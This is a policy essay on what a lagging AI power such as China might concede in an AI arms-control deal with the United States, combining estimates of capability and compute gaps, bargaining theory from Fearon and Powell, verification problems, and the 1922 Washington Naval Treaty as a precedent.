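# Arms-Control Deals Between a Leading and a Lagging AI Power: What the Lagging State Would Have to Concede

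## The AI gap between the United States and China, and what a deal would limit

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin used the term "arms control" broadly, to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less expensive to prepare for. This includes disarmament, but also hotlines, ceilings on numbers of weapons, and bans on one kind of test. The parties don't need to trust each other. Each only has to prefer the agreement to having none.

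Since 2023 researchers have proposed a series of international agreements to limit AI, and any such agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China. The United States is the leading state, or leader, because it has more advanced AI systems and more computing power. China is the lagging state, or follower, but it is close enough behind to matter. Because of this gap, a limit with the same wording for both sides can burden one far more than the other, and the side that gains more may have to make concessions in return. The size of those concessions depends on what the agreement limits and how far apart the two countries are.

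### What an agreement could limit

A deal could limit training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI. The signatories raise the cap each time an agreed condition is met, and a high enough cap amounts to ending the agreement. The cap slows AI progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms keep improving the models trained under it. A state with stronger researchers could therefore gain ground while complying with the agreement.

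An agreement could also limit a country's total compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses to train and run AI. The United States already restricts China's compute through its own export controls on chips and chipmaking tools. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that Washington should use these controls to manage the ratio between the two countries' totals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants chip sales to stop whenever the American advantage falls below 10 to 1. Both proposals are for American law. A treaty could also fix a ratio, but China would then have to formally agree to have less compute than the United States.

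Limits on capabilities would ban models that can do particular things, regardless of what it took to train them. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, sees a shared interest in such limits in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, because a terrorist group that used AI to build a biological weapon would endanger both countries. Limits on military uses are a separate category, and the only one in which the two governments have made a significant commitment. In 2024 they agreed that a human, not an AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. McGuire doubts that they will extend this agreement to other military uses, because he thinks there is no other military field in which both sides would willingly give up what AI offers.

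Finally, a deal could limit the release of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish theirs, which makes their models "open-weight", while the strongest American models stay closed. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one of the Chinese models in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that users who run such a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. Unlike a cap on the largest training runs, which would bind the United States first, a ban on releasing weights would mainly restrict China.

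### The gap in months

The usual way to state the gap is the raw lead: how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now. To find it, analysts need one scale for models that have taken different tests. The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) with a method that psychologists devised for human examinations. In outline, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

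score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50 percent) and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer fits all three to the observed scores at once. On this index Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

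Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3. At that rate, the 8.7-point gap equals roughly seven and a half months of progress.

CAISI independently reached a similar figure. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them kept private so that no developer could have trained on the questions, and estimated the lag at about eight months. In July it judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a gap of six months between the two releases.

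After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, estimates of the gap diverged for a few weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at one kind of web programming. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, concluded that China had caught up. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, was the fullest attempt to measure the gap. It found a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's.

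By December the American companies had widened their lead again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth in the Artificial Analysis ranking of 8 December with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been four points. It widened partly because a new version of the test gives 60 percent of its weight to unpublished questions. But the last six points came from faster American progress. In a little over a month, the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Although the estimates of seven and eight months are older than July's, they probably describe the end of 2026 better.

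### Why the scores disagree

Some published figures are far smaller than any of these. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, with an American lead of 2.7 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent, a record low. These figures are differences in test scores, which shrink when a test becomes too easy for everyone. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But on PortBench, a private test in which the model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80.1 percent.

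Developers also choose which tests to publish. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, and scaling01 observes that none of them covered cyberattack, biology or serious mathematics. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the first of these. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. K3 was also given 41 known flaws in a browser component and never took full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20. This gap matters more than the one in web design to a negotiator worried about AI as a weapon.

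Another reason to treat every figure in months as a low estimate is that they all compare models outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that American companies hold back their strongest systems for longer than Chinese companies do.

### The gap in compute

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates the practical performance of some chips and understates that of others.

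Phillips-Robins and Tan put the American advantage in April 2026 somewhere between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Newer work suggests a smaller ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives shares drawn from customs records and Chinese production: since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, or roughly 7 to 1. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count China's chips one source at a time, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, with these results:

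| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Against a world total of about 20 million, this gives China 14 percent. Without the rented chips, the share drops to 9 percent, close to Epoch AI's tenth, so much of the disagreement is about whether a chip in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company should count toward China's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites about 11 percent, but in gigawatts, which measure the electricity chips draw rather than the work they do. Estimates of production and smuggling also differ. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips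 in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it could make 800,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, is nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. An agreement that fixed a ratio would require both governments to accept the same set of numbers.

The gap is widest in yearly production, which shows where the stock is heading. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's production is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Without foreign supplies, its output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. McGuire's figure for 2026 is about 2 percent, but it compares China with all American firms combined.

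China is only seven or eight months behind despite having a tenth of the compute and a few percent of the production. One explanation is that following is easier than leading, because the leader's models show which directions work. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. scaling01 lists both among the likely causes but cannot say how much each contributes. If their contribution is large, the raw lead understates the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. This is consistent with scaling01's projection that a Chinese developer will match Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after its April release, compared with K3's raw lag of about five months.

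### What eight months is worth

McGuire and scaling01 describe AI capabilities as doubling about every four months. scaling01 measures how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. An eight-month lead is two doublings, so the leader's models can handle tasks four times as long as the follower's can. If the pace stays steady, the follower gets each new ability eight months late. Its companies lose sales as a result, and the leader's armed forces and spies get a temporary advantage from each new ability.

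An eight-month lead matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader's models make research four times as fast. In the eight months before the follower's models can do the same, the leader does as much research as would have taken 32 months at the old pace. The follower is still eight months behind, but the gap between the two sides' systems has quadrupled. The follower may also fall more than eight months behind, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips, and it has far fewer of them.

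Nobody can yet tell from the data how near this is. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its own model, Claude, has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent, and that the AI agents working for each OpenAI researcher now do 5.7 working days of work a day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner the results arrive. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest went at the old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). An eight-month lead would then equal just under 11 months of work at the old speed. If the share were 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast, and the same lead would equal more than six years of work.

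### Who must compensate whom

Two kinds of deal are possible, and they divide the gains differently. A mutual freeze stops both countries where they are. The leader keeps its advantage but can't extend it, and the follower accepts second place in exchange for not falling further behind. The other kind lets the follower catch up before the limit binds both countries. The leader would lose its advantage, so it would want much more in return. Under either deal, a government that expects uncontrolled AI to be a catastrophe would ask for less, because it gains from a limit even if its rival gains more.

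Judging by the compute figures, the lagging state should be the one to make concessions in exchange for a freeze. Its share of chip production is small and may shrink, so its position without an agreement gets worse each year. Chinese strategists have tended to take the opposite view. McGuire cites military writers in China who call arms control a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages, and who blame Soviet concessions for the Soviet decline. On this view, accepting a freeze is itself a concession, and the leader should give something in return.

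Which of them is right depends partly on a forecast of whether Chinese models will overtake American ones. In July scaling01 extended the trend lines on both indexes and projected that Chinese models would take the lead in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. If China believed the first projection, it would want compensation for giving up an expected lead, whereas under the second a deal would halt a race it expected to lose. The December scores favour the second projection, but Chinese officials who read of a 3 percent gap in October may not enter negotiations believing that China is the side that needs a deal.

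## When a deal between unequal powers is possible

How much a state will concede for an agreement depends on its walk-away value, which is what it expects to get without one. No government knowingly signs terms worth less to it than that. The terms that both governments prefer to their walk-away values form the bargaining range. If that range is empty, no deal is possible.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight instead of agreeing on a split. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Because both sides lose something by fighting, such a split should nearly always exist. The same reasoning applies to a race for superintelligence,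 meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field, if the race endangers both sides.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that control of the future is worth 100, and that a catastrophe, such as a war or the loss of human control over AI, leaves both states with nothing. The leader would win a race with probability 0.8 and the follower with probability 0.2. A race carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe and a deal carries 5 percent. The walk-away values are:

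- leader: 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56
- follower: 0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14

Under a deal, the two states have 95 to divide (0.95 × 100). The leader needs at least 56 of it, or 58.9 percent. The follower needs 14, so it can concede up to 85.3 percent. Both states are better off than racing if the leader's share falls between those two percentages.

An equal split is outside the range because it would give each state 47.5, which is more than three times the follower's walk-away value but 8.5 less than the leader's. A 70–30 split would work because it would give the leader 66.5 and the follower 28.5, more than either would get by walking away. The leader would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning the race were about 68 percent or lower.

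A limit with the same wording for both parties will seldom produce a 70–30 split, but the follower can make up the difference with a side payment, a concession outside the field that the treaty limits. Starting from the equal split, the follower would have to give the leader something worth at least 8.5 to the leader, and could lose up to 33.5 itself before it would be better off without a deal. The concession can therefore be worth much less to the leader than to the follower. If the follower gives up 20 and the leader gains only 10, both are still better off than without a deal, with 57.5 for the leader and 27.5 for the follower.

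Fearon thinks side payments can make almost any dispute divisible. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But Fearon adds that nationalism has since made territory much harder to trade. Even when a payment is affordable, a government may be unable to defend it at home.

### What creates the range and what divides it

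If both governments agree on the risk of a race (r) and the risk under a deal (d), the width of the range is

(r − d) / (1 − d)

The leader's chance of winning cancels out, so the width would be the same between equals. In the example it is 0.25 / 0.95, or 26.3 percentage points.

| Beliefs | Leader needs at least | Follower can concede up to | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: race risk 30%, leader wins 50% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 26.3 |
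| Both: race risk 30%, leader wins 80% | 58.9% | 85.3% | 26.3 |
| Both: race risk 30%, leader wins 95% | 70.0% | 96.3% | 26.3 |
| Both: race risk 10%, leader wins 80% | 75.8% | 81.1% | 5.3 |
| Leader: risk 10%, wins 90%; follower: risk 30%, leader wins 80% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |

A larger gap between the two states shifts the whole range of deals both would accept in the leader's favour, but does not narrow it. The range exists because both states believe they share a danger. It narrows if they think the danger is smaller, and would vanish if they thought a race was no riskier than a deal.

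The last row of the table shows a confident leader. It believes that the risk is 10 percent and its chance of winning is 90 percent, so it values a race at 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and demands 85.3 percent. The follower, whose beliefs haven't changed, can concede at most that much. Only one split is therefore acceptable to both, and if the leader were slightly more confident, no deal would be possible.

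Most of the increase comes from the leader's view of the danger. If the follower persuaded the leader that the risk was 30 percent, the demand would drop by 19 points. If the follower instead narrowed the technical gap until the leader put its own chances at 80 percent, the demand would drop by 9.5 points. With these numbers, evidence of danger would help a lagging state more than progress in catching up.

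### Hidden strength and honest disagreement

In the confident leader's case, the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to 110 percent, so at least one estimate is wrong. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information would reach the same estimate, so lasting disagreement about relative strength must come from private information, which one side has and the other lacks. Both could gain by sharing it, but each also gains by exaggerating its strength. If a state gives up nothing and risks nothing by making a claim, a weak state will make the same claim as a strong one, and the listener learns nothing from it.

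A state can also gain more by hiding its strength than by revealing it to win a compromise. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not prove this to Russia without weakening its planned attack, and Russia refused to compromise.

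Unreleased AI models create a similar difficulty. Washington could support a demand for large concessions by showing Beijing what American companies have built, but this would also show Chinese developers what is possible and perhaps how to achieve it. China could support its claim to be close behind by disclosing all its chips, including the smuggled ones, but it would probably lose some suppliers as a result.

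Disagreement about the risk of catastrophe is harder to explain by private information, since much of the relevant research is public. Analysts can read the same evidence and differ because the subject is too complex for anyone to work out fully. Fearon calls this bounded rationality and suspects that it may matter more than private information in disputes about relative power. He knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness led a government to lower its estimate of its own chances in a war. If the disagreement about AI risk is of this kind, a serious accident or tests that both governments had run would do more to settle it than an exchange of secrets.

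### Promises that a shift in power would undo

Two governments can agree on every number and still fail to reach a deal because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Under his condition, bargaining between states that care enough about the future breaks down if power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus an agreement would save.

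In the worked example, a deal is worth 95 in total and a race 70, so the surplus is 25. Suppose a deal lets the follower catch up, and nearly all the benefits come afterwards. Once the follower's chance of winning a new race reaches 50 percent, it can threaten to race unless it gets 35. That leaves the leader 60, still more than the 56 it can expect from racing now. If the follower's chance reached 60 percent, it could insist on 42 and leave the leader only 53. A leader that foresaw this would race now. The leader gains from a deal only if the follower's chance stays below about 56 percent, so in this example it can tolerate parity but not falling far behind.

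The follower has to worry about a shift in the other direction. Suppose better algorithms, which a cap on training would not prevent, made a race safer for the leader, so that it could win for certain at a 10 percent risk. The leader could then insist on 90 of the 95, leaving the follower with 5 instead of the 14 it could have had by racing at the start.

Concessions can shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. Powell shows that this danger depends on the size of each concession. If fighting destroys a fraction f of what the states are dividing, a single concession must raise one side's chance of victory by at least f / (1 − f) to make war certain. In the example, a race destroys 26 percent of the value of a deal, so the threshold is 36 percentage points. States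 could stay below it by making concessions in instalments, for instance by exchanging one year's chip sales for one year's compliance.

Another remedy, according to Fearon, is for a state that is about to become stronger to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals take compensating territory. For a lagging AI power, this favours concessions that limit its later growth over gifts that do not.

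A state will refuse some demands whatever it is offered in return. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which became readier to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate a Germany that wanted land in the east. The British government had learned that the most it would concede was less than Germany would accept.

### Inspections that expose too much

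The bargaining range in the example exists only if each state can see the other start to race. Suppose instead that a state could race alone in secret and be sure of winning. At a 30 percent risk, cheating would be worth 70 to either state. A deal would have to give each at least 70 to keep it from cheating, but there is only 95 to divide. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

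Whether a deal is possible is usually said to depend on verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps the agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to use what its inspectors learned to attack or to build up its own arms. No deal is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

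They also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however quickly a cheater could gain a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the rival would learn of the cheating at once and be in the same position as if it had never signed. A fast breakout (a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limit) therefore does not by itself rule out an AI agreement, but the other information that inspections would reveal may do so.

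Coe and Vaynman find their clearest case in Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to his personal security. Washington mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

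Britain had reason to refuse inspections of its forces in the early 1930s because the Admiralty had let some stocks of war material fall dangerously low and was relying on other countries not to know. A lagging state may have the same worry about AI. Inspectors who counted its working chips would also learn how far behind it was, and the leader might then see less reason to bargain.

How much an inspection exposes depends on the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies two criteria from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023): how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Military and civilian uses of AI are generally hard to tell apart, and AI is deeply built into both sectors. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish, because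 it would need the very largest data centres, and less integrated, because nobody yet depends on its product. States could also keep the training computers away from military ones.

They concede that training spread over many sites, or better algorithms, could weaken this case. The case may already be too optimistic, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which model is training inside, and analysts disagree widely about how much computing power China has.

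### Whether an informed leader would want to race

Katzke and Futerman reject the common description of the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Those who favour a race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. Such a large advantage would also probably require very rapid progress, which would leave less time to learn how to control the system. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

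If these dangers are great enough, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Verification could then work even if it were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

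A confident leader may not have these preferences. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe an American government that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. Verification could change its decision by lowering the estimated chance that China will build to below 10 percent. But this works because the government in their example cares only about survival. One that also values winning may race even when it is sure that its rival will not.

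The worked example shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be for the argument to hold. Under an equal split, mutual restraint is worth 47.5 to the leader, so it prefers restraint to racing unopposed only if it puts the risk above 52.5 percent. Under a 70–30 split in its favor, that threshold falls to 33.5 percent. A leader that puts the risk at 10 percent would hold back voluntarily only if it got almost 95 percent of the future.

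Katzke and Futerman argue that such a leader cannot consistently expect both a decisive prize and a safe race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists seven challenges that an American project to dominate AI would have to overcome, including keeping its lead, avoiding war and preventing a seizure of power at home. If the project had an independent 90 percent chance of overcoming each challenge, it would overcome all seven less than half the time. These are good arguments against confidence, but a negotiator has to deal with what the leader actually believes.

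Fearon doubted that a trust dilemma could trap two states for long, since they could talk and agree to hold back. If he is right, a race that continues after both governments have discussed it probably has another cause. At least one of them may think the danger is small, or expect the other to grow stronger and then break its word.

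## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: Japan accepts a smaller fleet

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. They agreed to stop, and the treaty they signed in Washington limited Japan to 60 percent of the tonnage allowed to each of the other two. It is the closest precedent for unequal limits on AI, because Japan publicly accepted a fixed lower limit without having lost a war.

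The United States led this race because of its capacity to build ships. Britain still had the largest navy, but its big ships were ageing. American plans drawn up between 1916 and 1919 would have produced 50 modern battleships. Japan's parliament had approved a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which are faster and more lightly armoured. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) puts Japan's economy at less than a fifth the size of America's and its naval construction at up to a third of the national budget.

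### From 70 percent to 60

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921. He surprised most delegates, who expected a speech of welcome, by proposing that the three navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap 30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese ships, some of them unfinished. Markle's figure of 25 for Japan probably includes ships that its yards had not yet begun. The remaining fleets would stand at 5:5:3, roughly the existing ratio. Hughes chose existing strength as the standard because he thought demands would rise without end if each country argued from its own needs.

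Japan's delegates had no instructions about a ratio, but their navy believed that it needed 70 percent of American strength. Its planners expected to fight the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet afterwards. Suppose the Americans had ten battleships, five in each ocean. Japan would then have seven ships at 70 percent and six at 60 percent. In a simple model of battle that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, fighting strength grows with the square of the number of ships. After sinking the first five, Japan would have the equivalent of this many left to face the other five:

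- at 70 percent: √(7² − 5²) = 4.9 ships
- at 60 percent: √(6² − 5²) = 3.3 ships

By this rough measure, 70 percent gave Japan an almost even chance in the second battle and 60 percent meant probable defeat.

The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the Japanese delegation. On 17 November he told reporters that 70 percent was absolutely necessary, but a few hours later he told them Japan should have slightly more than 60 percent. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, reported that the prime minister was satisfied with Hughes's plan apart from slight changes, and that the government would probably not support Katō if he took an extreme position. Hughes replied on 27 November that he would not change his position.

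The next day Tokyo cabled its delegation a series of positions, to be tried in this order:

1. 70 percent.
2. 65 percent.
3. 60 percent, if Japan could keep the new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers agreed to reduce or freeze their fortifications in the Pacific.
4. 60 percent on Hughes's original terms, which the delegates should avoid if possible.

Hughes's offer therefore fell within the bargaining range. Katō explained why in a cable of 1 December. If the conference failed, he expected a naval race that would leave Japan with less than 60 percent and without the British alliance or an agreement on Pacific bases. On the same day he told Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that the Japanese public saw American spending in the Philippines and Guam as a menace, and that an understanding about bases would make 60 percent easier to explain at home. Balfour passed this on to Hughes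 with Katō's approval. On 10 December the Japanese government gave up its demand for 70 percent.

The argument over *Mutsu* took a few more days. The Japanese called the ship complete, while Hughes's experts said it was unfinished and should be scrapped. The Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for it. Hughes and Balfour let Japan keep it, but in return the United States could complete two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones, scrapping older ships when these were ready. Together, the three navies ended up with five modern battleships beyond those Hughes had proposed.

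The powers took until the end of January to agree on the bases. A joint statement of 15 December froze fortifications on Pacific islands but exempted "the islands composing Japan proper", a phrase that nobody had defined. The British then noticed that the statement covered all their Pacific possessions, and Balfour proposed limiting the freeze to a rectangle in the western Pacific. Tokyo objected because the new text would also cover the Bonin Islands and Amami-Oshima, which it governed as part of Japan. Katō advised his government that it could in theory withdraw its acceptance of 60 percent but in practice had no choice. Japan finally let the freeze cover these islands as well as Okinawa and the Kuriles, and the United States included the Aleutians in return. The treaty was ready for signature on 6 February 1922.

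### What the American codebreakers contributed

Hughes was reading many of these cables. Herbert Yardley's small codebreaking bureau, later known as the Black Chamber, had broken the Japanese diplomatic cipher, and its translations reached Hughes between a day and two weeks after Tokyo or the delegation sent the originals. The U.S. Army says that Yardley's team worked through nearly 5,000 messages and that knowing Japan's lowest acceptable ratio put the United States in a powerful position. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history, calls the decrypts "of mixed importance" because some came late and repeated what newspapers had printed, but credits them with helping to move Japan to that minimum.

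The dates suggest that codebreaking played a smaller role than the Army's account does. Hughes announced his ratio 16 days before Tokyo sent its list of positions, and he never changed it. Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed a plan Hughes already had. The decrypts also agreed with Warren's reports from Tokyo, which needed no codebreaking. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, adds that the *New York Times* guessed how far Japan would give way, and that Britain and the United States might have got 5:5:3 anyway because both demanded it and were in a strong position. British codebreakers were better than Yardley's, but they learned little of importance about Japan because Tokyo sent its main instructions over cables that Britain could not tap.

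The decrypts probably made it easier for Hughes to refuse a compromise. Without them he might have settled for 65 percent. For capital ships, the difference between 65 and 60 percent was 26,250 tons, less than the largest battleship the treaty allowed.

Hughes also learned from them what Japan wanted in exchange. An American military intelligence summary in October had already ranked a ban on Pacific fortifications above the fleet ratio among Japan's aims. The cable of 28 November confirmed that Japan linked the two, but its fourth position showed that Tokyo had not ruled out accepting 60 percent with nothing in return. Hughes still granted both *Mutsu* and the freeze on bases. He could probably have conceded less, but he gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, and Katō needed a concession to show at home.

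### What Japan gave and what it got

The naval treaty, published in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contained only part of the bargain. The same governments negotiated the rest in separate agreements in Washington that winter.

| | Term | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan gave | A ceiling of 315,000 tons of capital ships, against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain | Naval treaty, Article IV |
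| Japan gave | No new bases or fortifications in the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa or the Pescadores | Naval treaty, Article XIX |
| Japan gave | Its alliance with Britain, dating from 1902 | Four-Power Treaty, 13 December 1921 |
| Japan gave | The return of Shandong to Chinese control | Treaty with China, 4 February 1922 |
| Japan got | *Mutsu* | Naval treaty, list of ships to keep |
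| Japan got | No new American bases or fortifications in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, and no new British ones in Hong Kong | Naval treaty, Article XIX |
| Japan got | An end to the American and British building programmes, apart from the four ships agreed in exchange for *Mutsu* | Naval treaty, Articles II and III |

The tonnages in Article IV were limits for replacement ships, which the fleets would approach as old vessels retired. At first Japan kept 301,320 tons, about 57 percent of the American total. The freeze on bases did not cover Hawaii, Australia or New Zealand. It applied to British possessions only east of the 110th meridian, so Britain could still fortify Singapore.

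Even with these exceptions, the freeze greatly benefited Japan. A battle fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards near where it fights, so without a strong base west of Hawaii, the United States would have struggled to use its larger fleet near Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the lower ratio. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also saw an advantage in the ratio itself, because the agreement would shrink America's fleet and make it less of a threat.

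Japan's concessions outside the naval treaty are harder to assess. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Conference* describes the Four-Power Treaty as essentially superseding Japan's alliance with Britain. Under the treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a crisis. Japan lost its most important ally, and the United States no longer had to plan for a war against both navies. But Japan could not have kept the alliance without Britain's agreement, and some British officials already doubted that they needed it, since they no longer feared for India. Japan was therefore partly giving up something it was likely to lose anyway.

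Japan made a clearer sacrifice in Shandong. It had taken over Germany's position in the Chinese province during the war, and the Paris peace conference had let it stay. Ferris considers Japan's real sacrifice at Washington to be its loss of influence on the Asian mainland. An American naval writer, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), described the political settlement as the first step in the whole plan, because better conditions in the Far East would make war in the Pacific less likely and so allow a general limit on armaments.

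### Why the United States gave up its programme

The US Navy's General Board, a council of senior officers, had instead asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's and continued work on fortified bases in the Pacific. Elihu Root, one of the American delegates, asked whether Congress would pay for this. Two other delegates, Senators Henry Cabot Lodge, a Republican, and Oscar Underwood, a Democrat, told him there was no chance.

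If the senators were right, Hughes was giving up ships and bases that the United States would probably never have finished. Without a treaty, Congress might have cut the programme while Britain and Japan went on building. The freeze on bases was an even better trade for him, because Japan valued it highly and Congress would have refused to fund the bases anyway.

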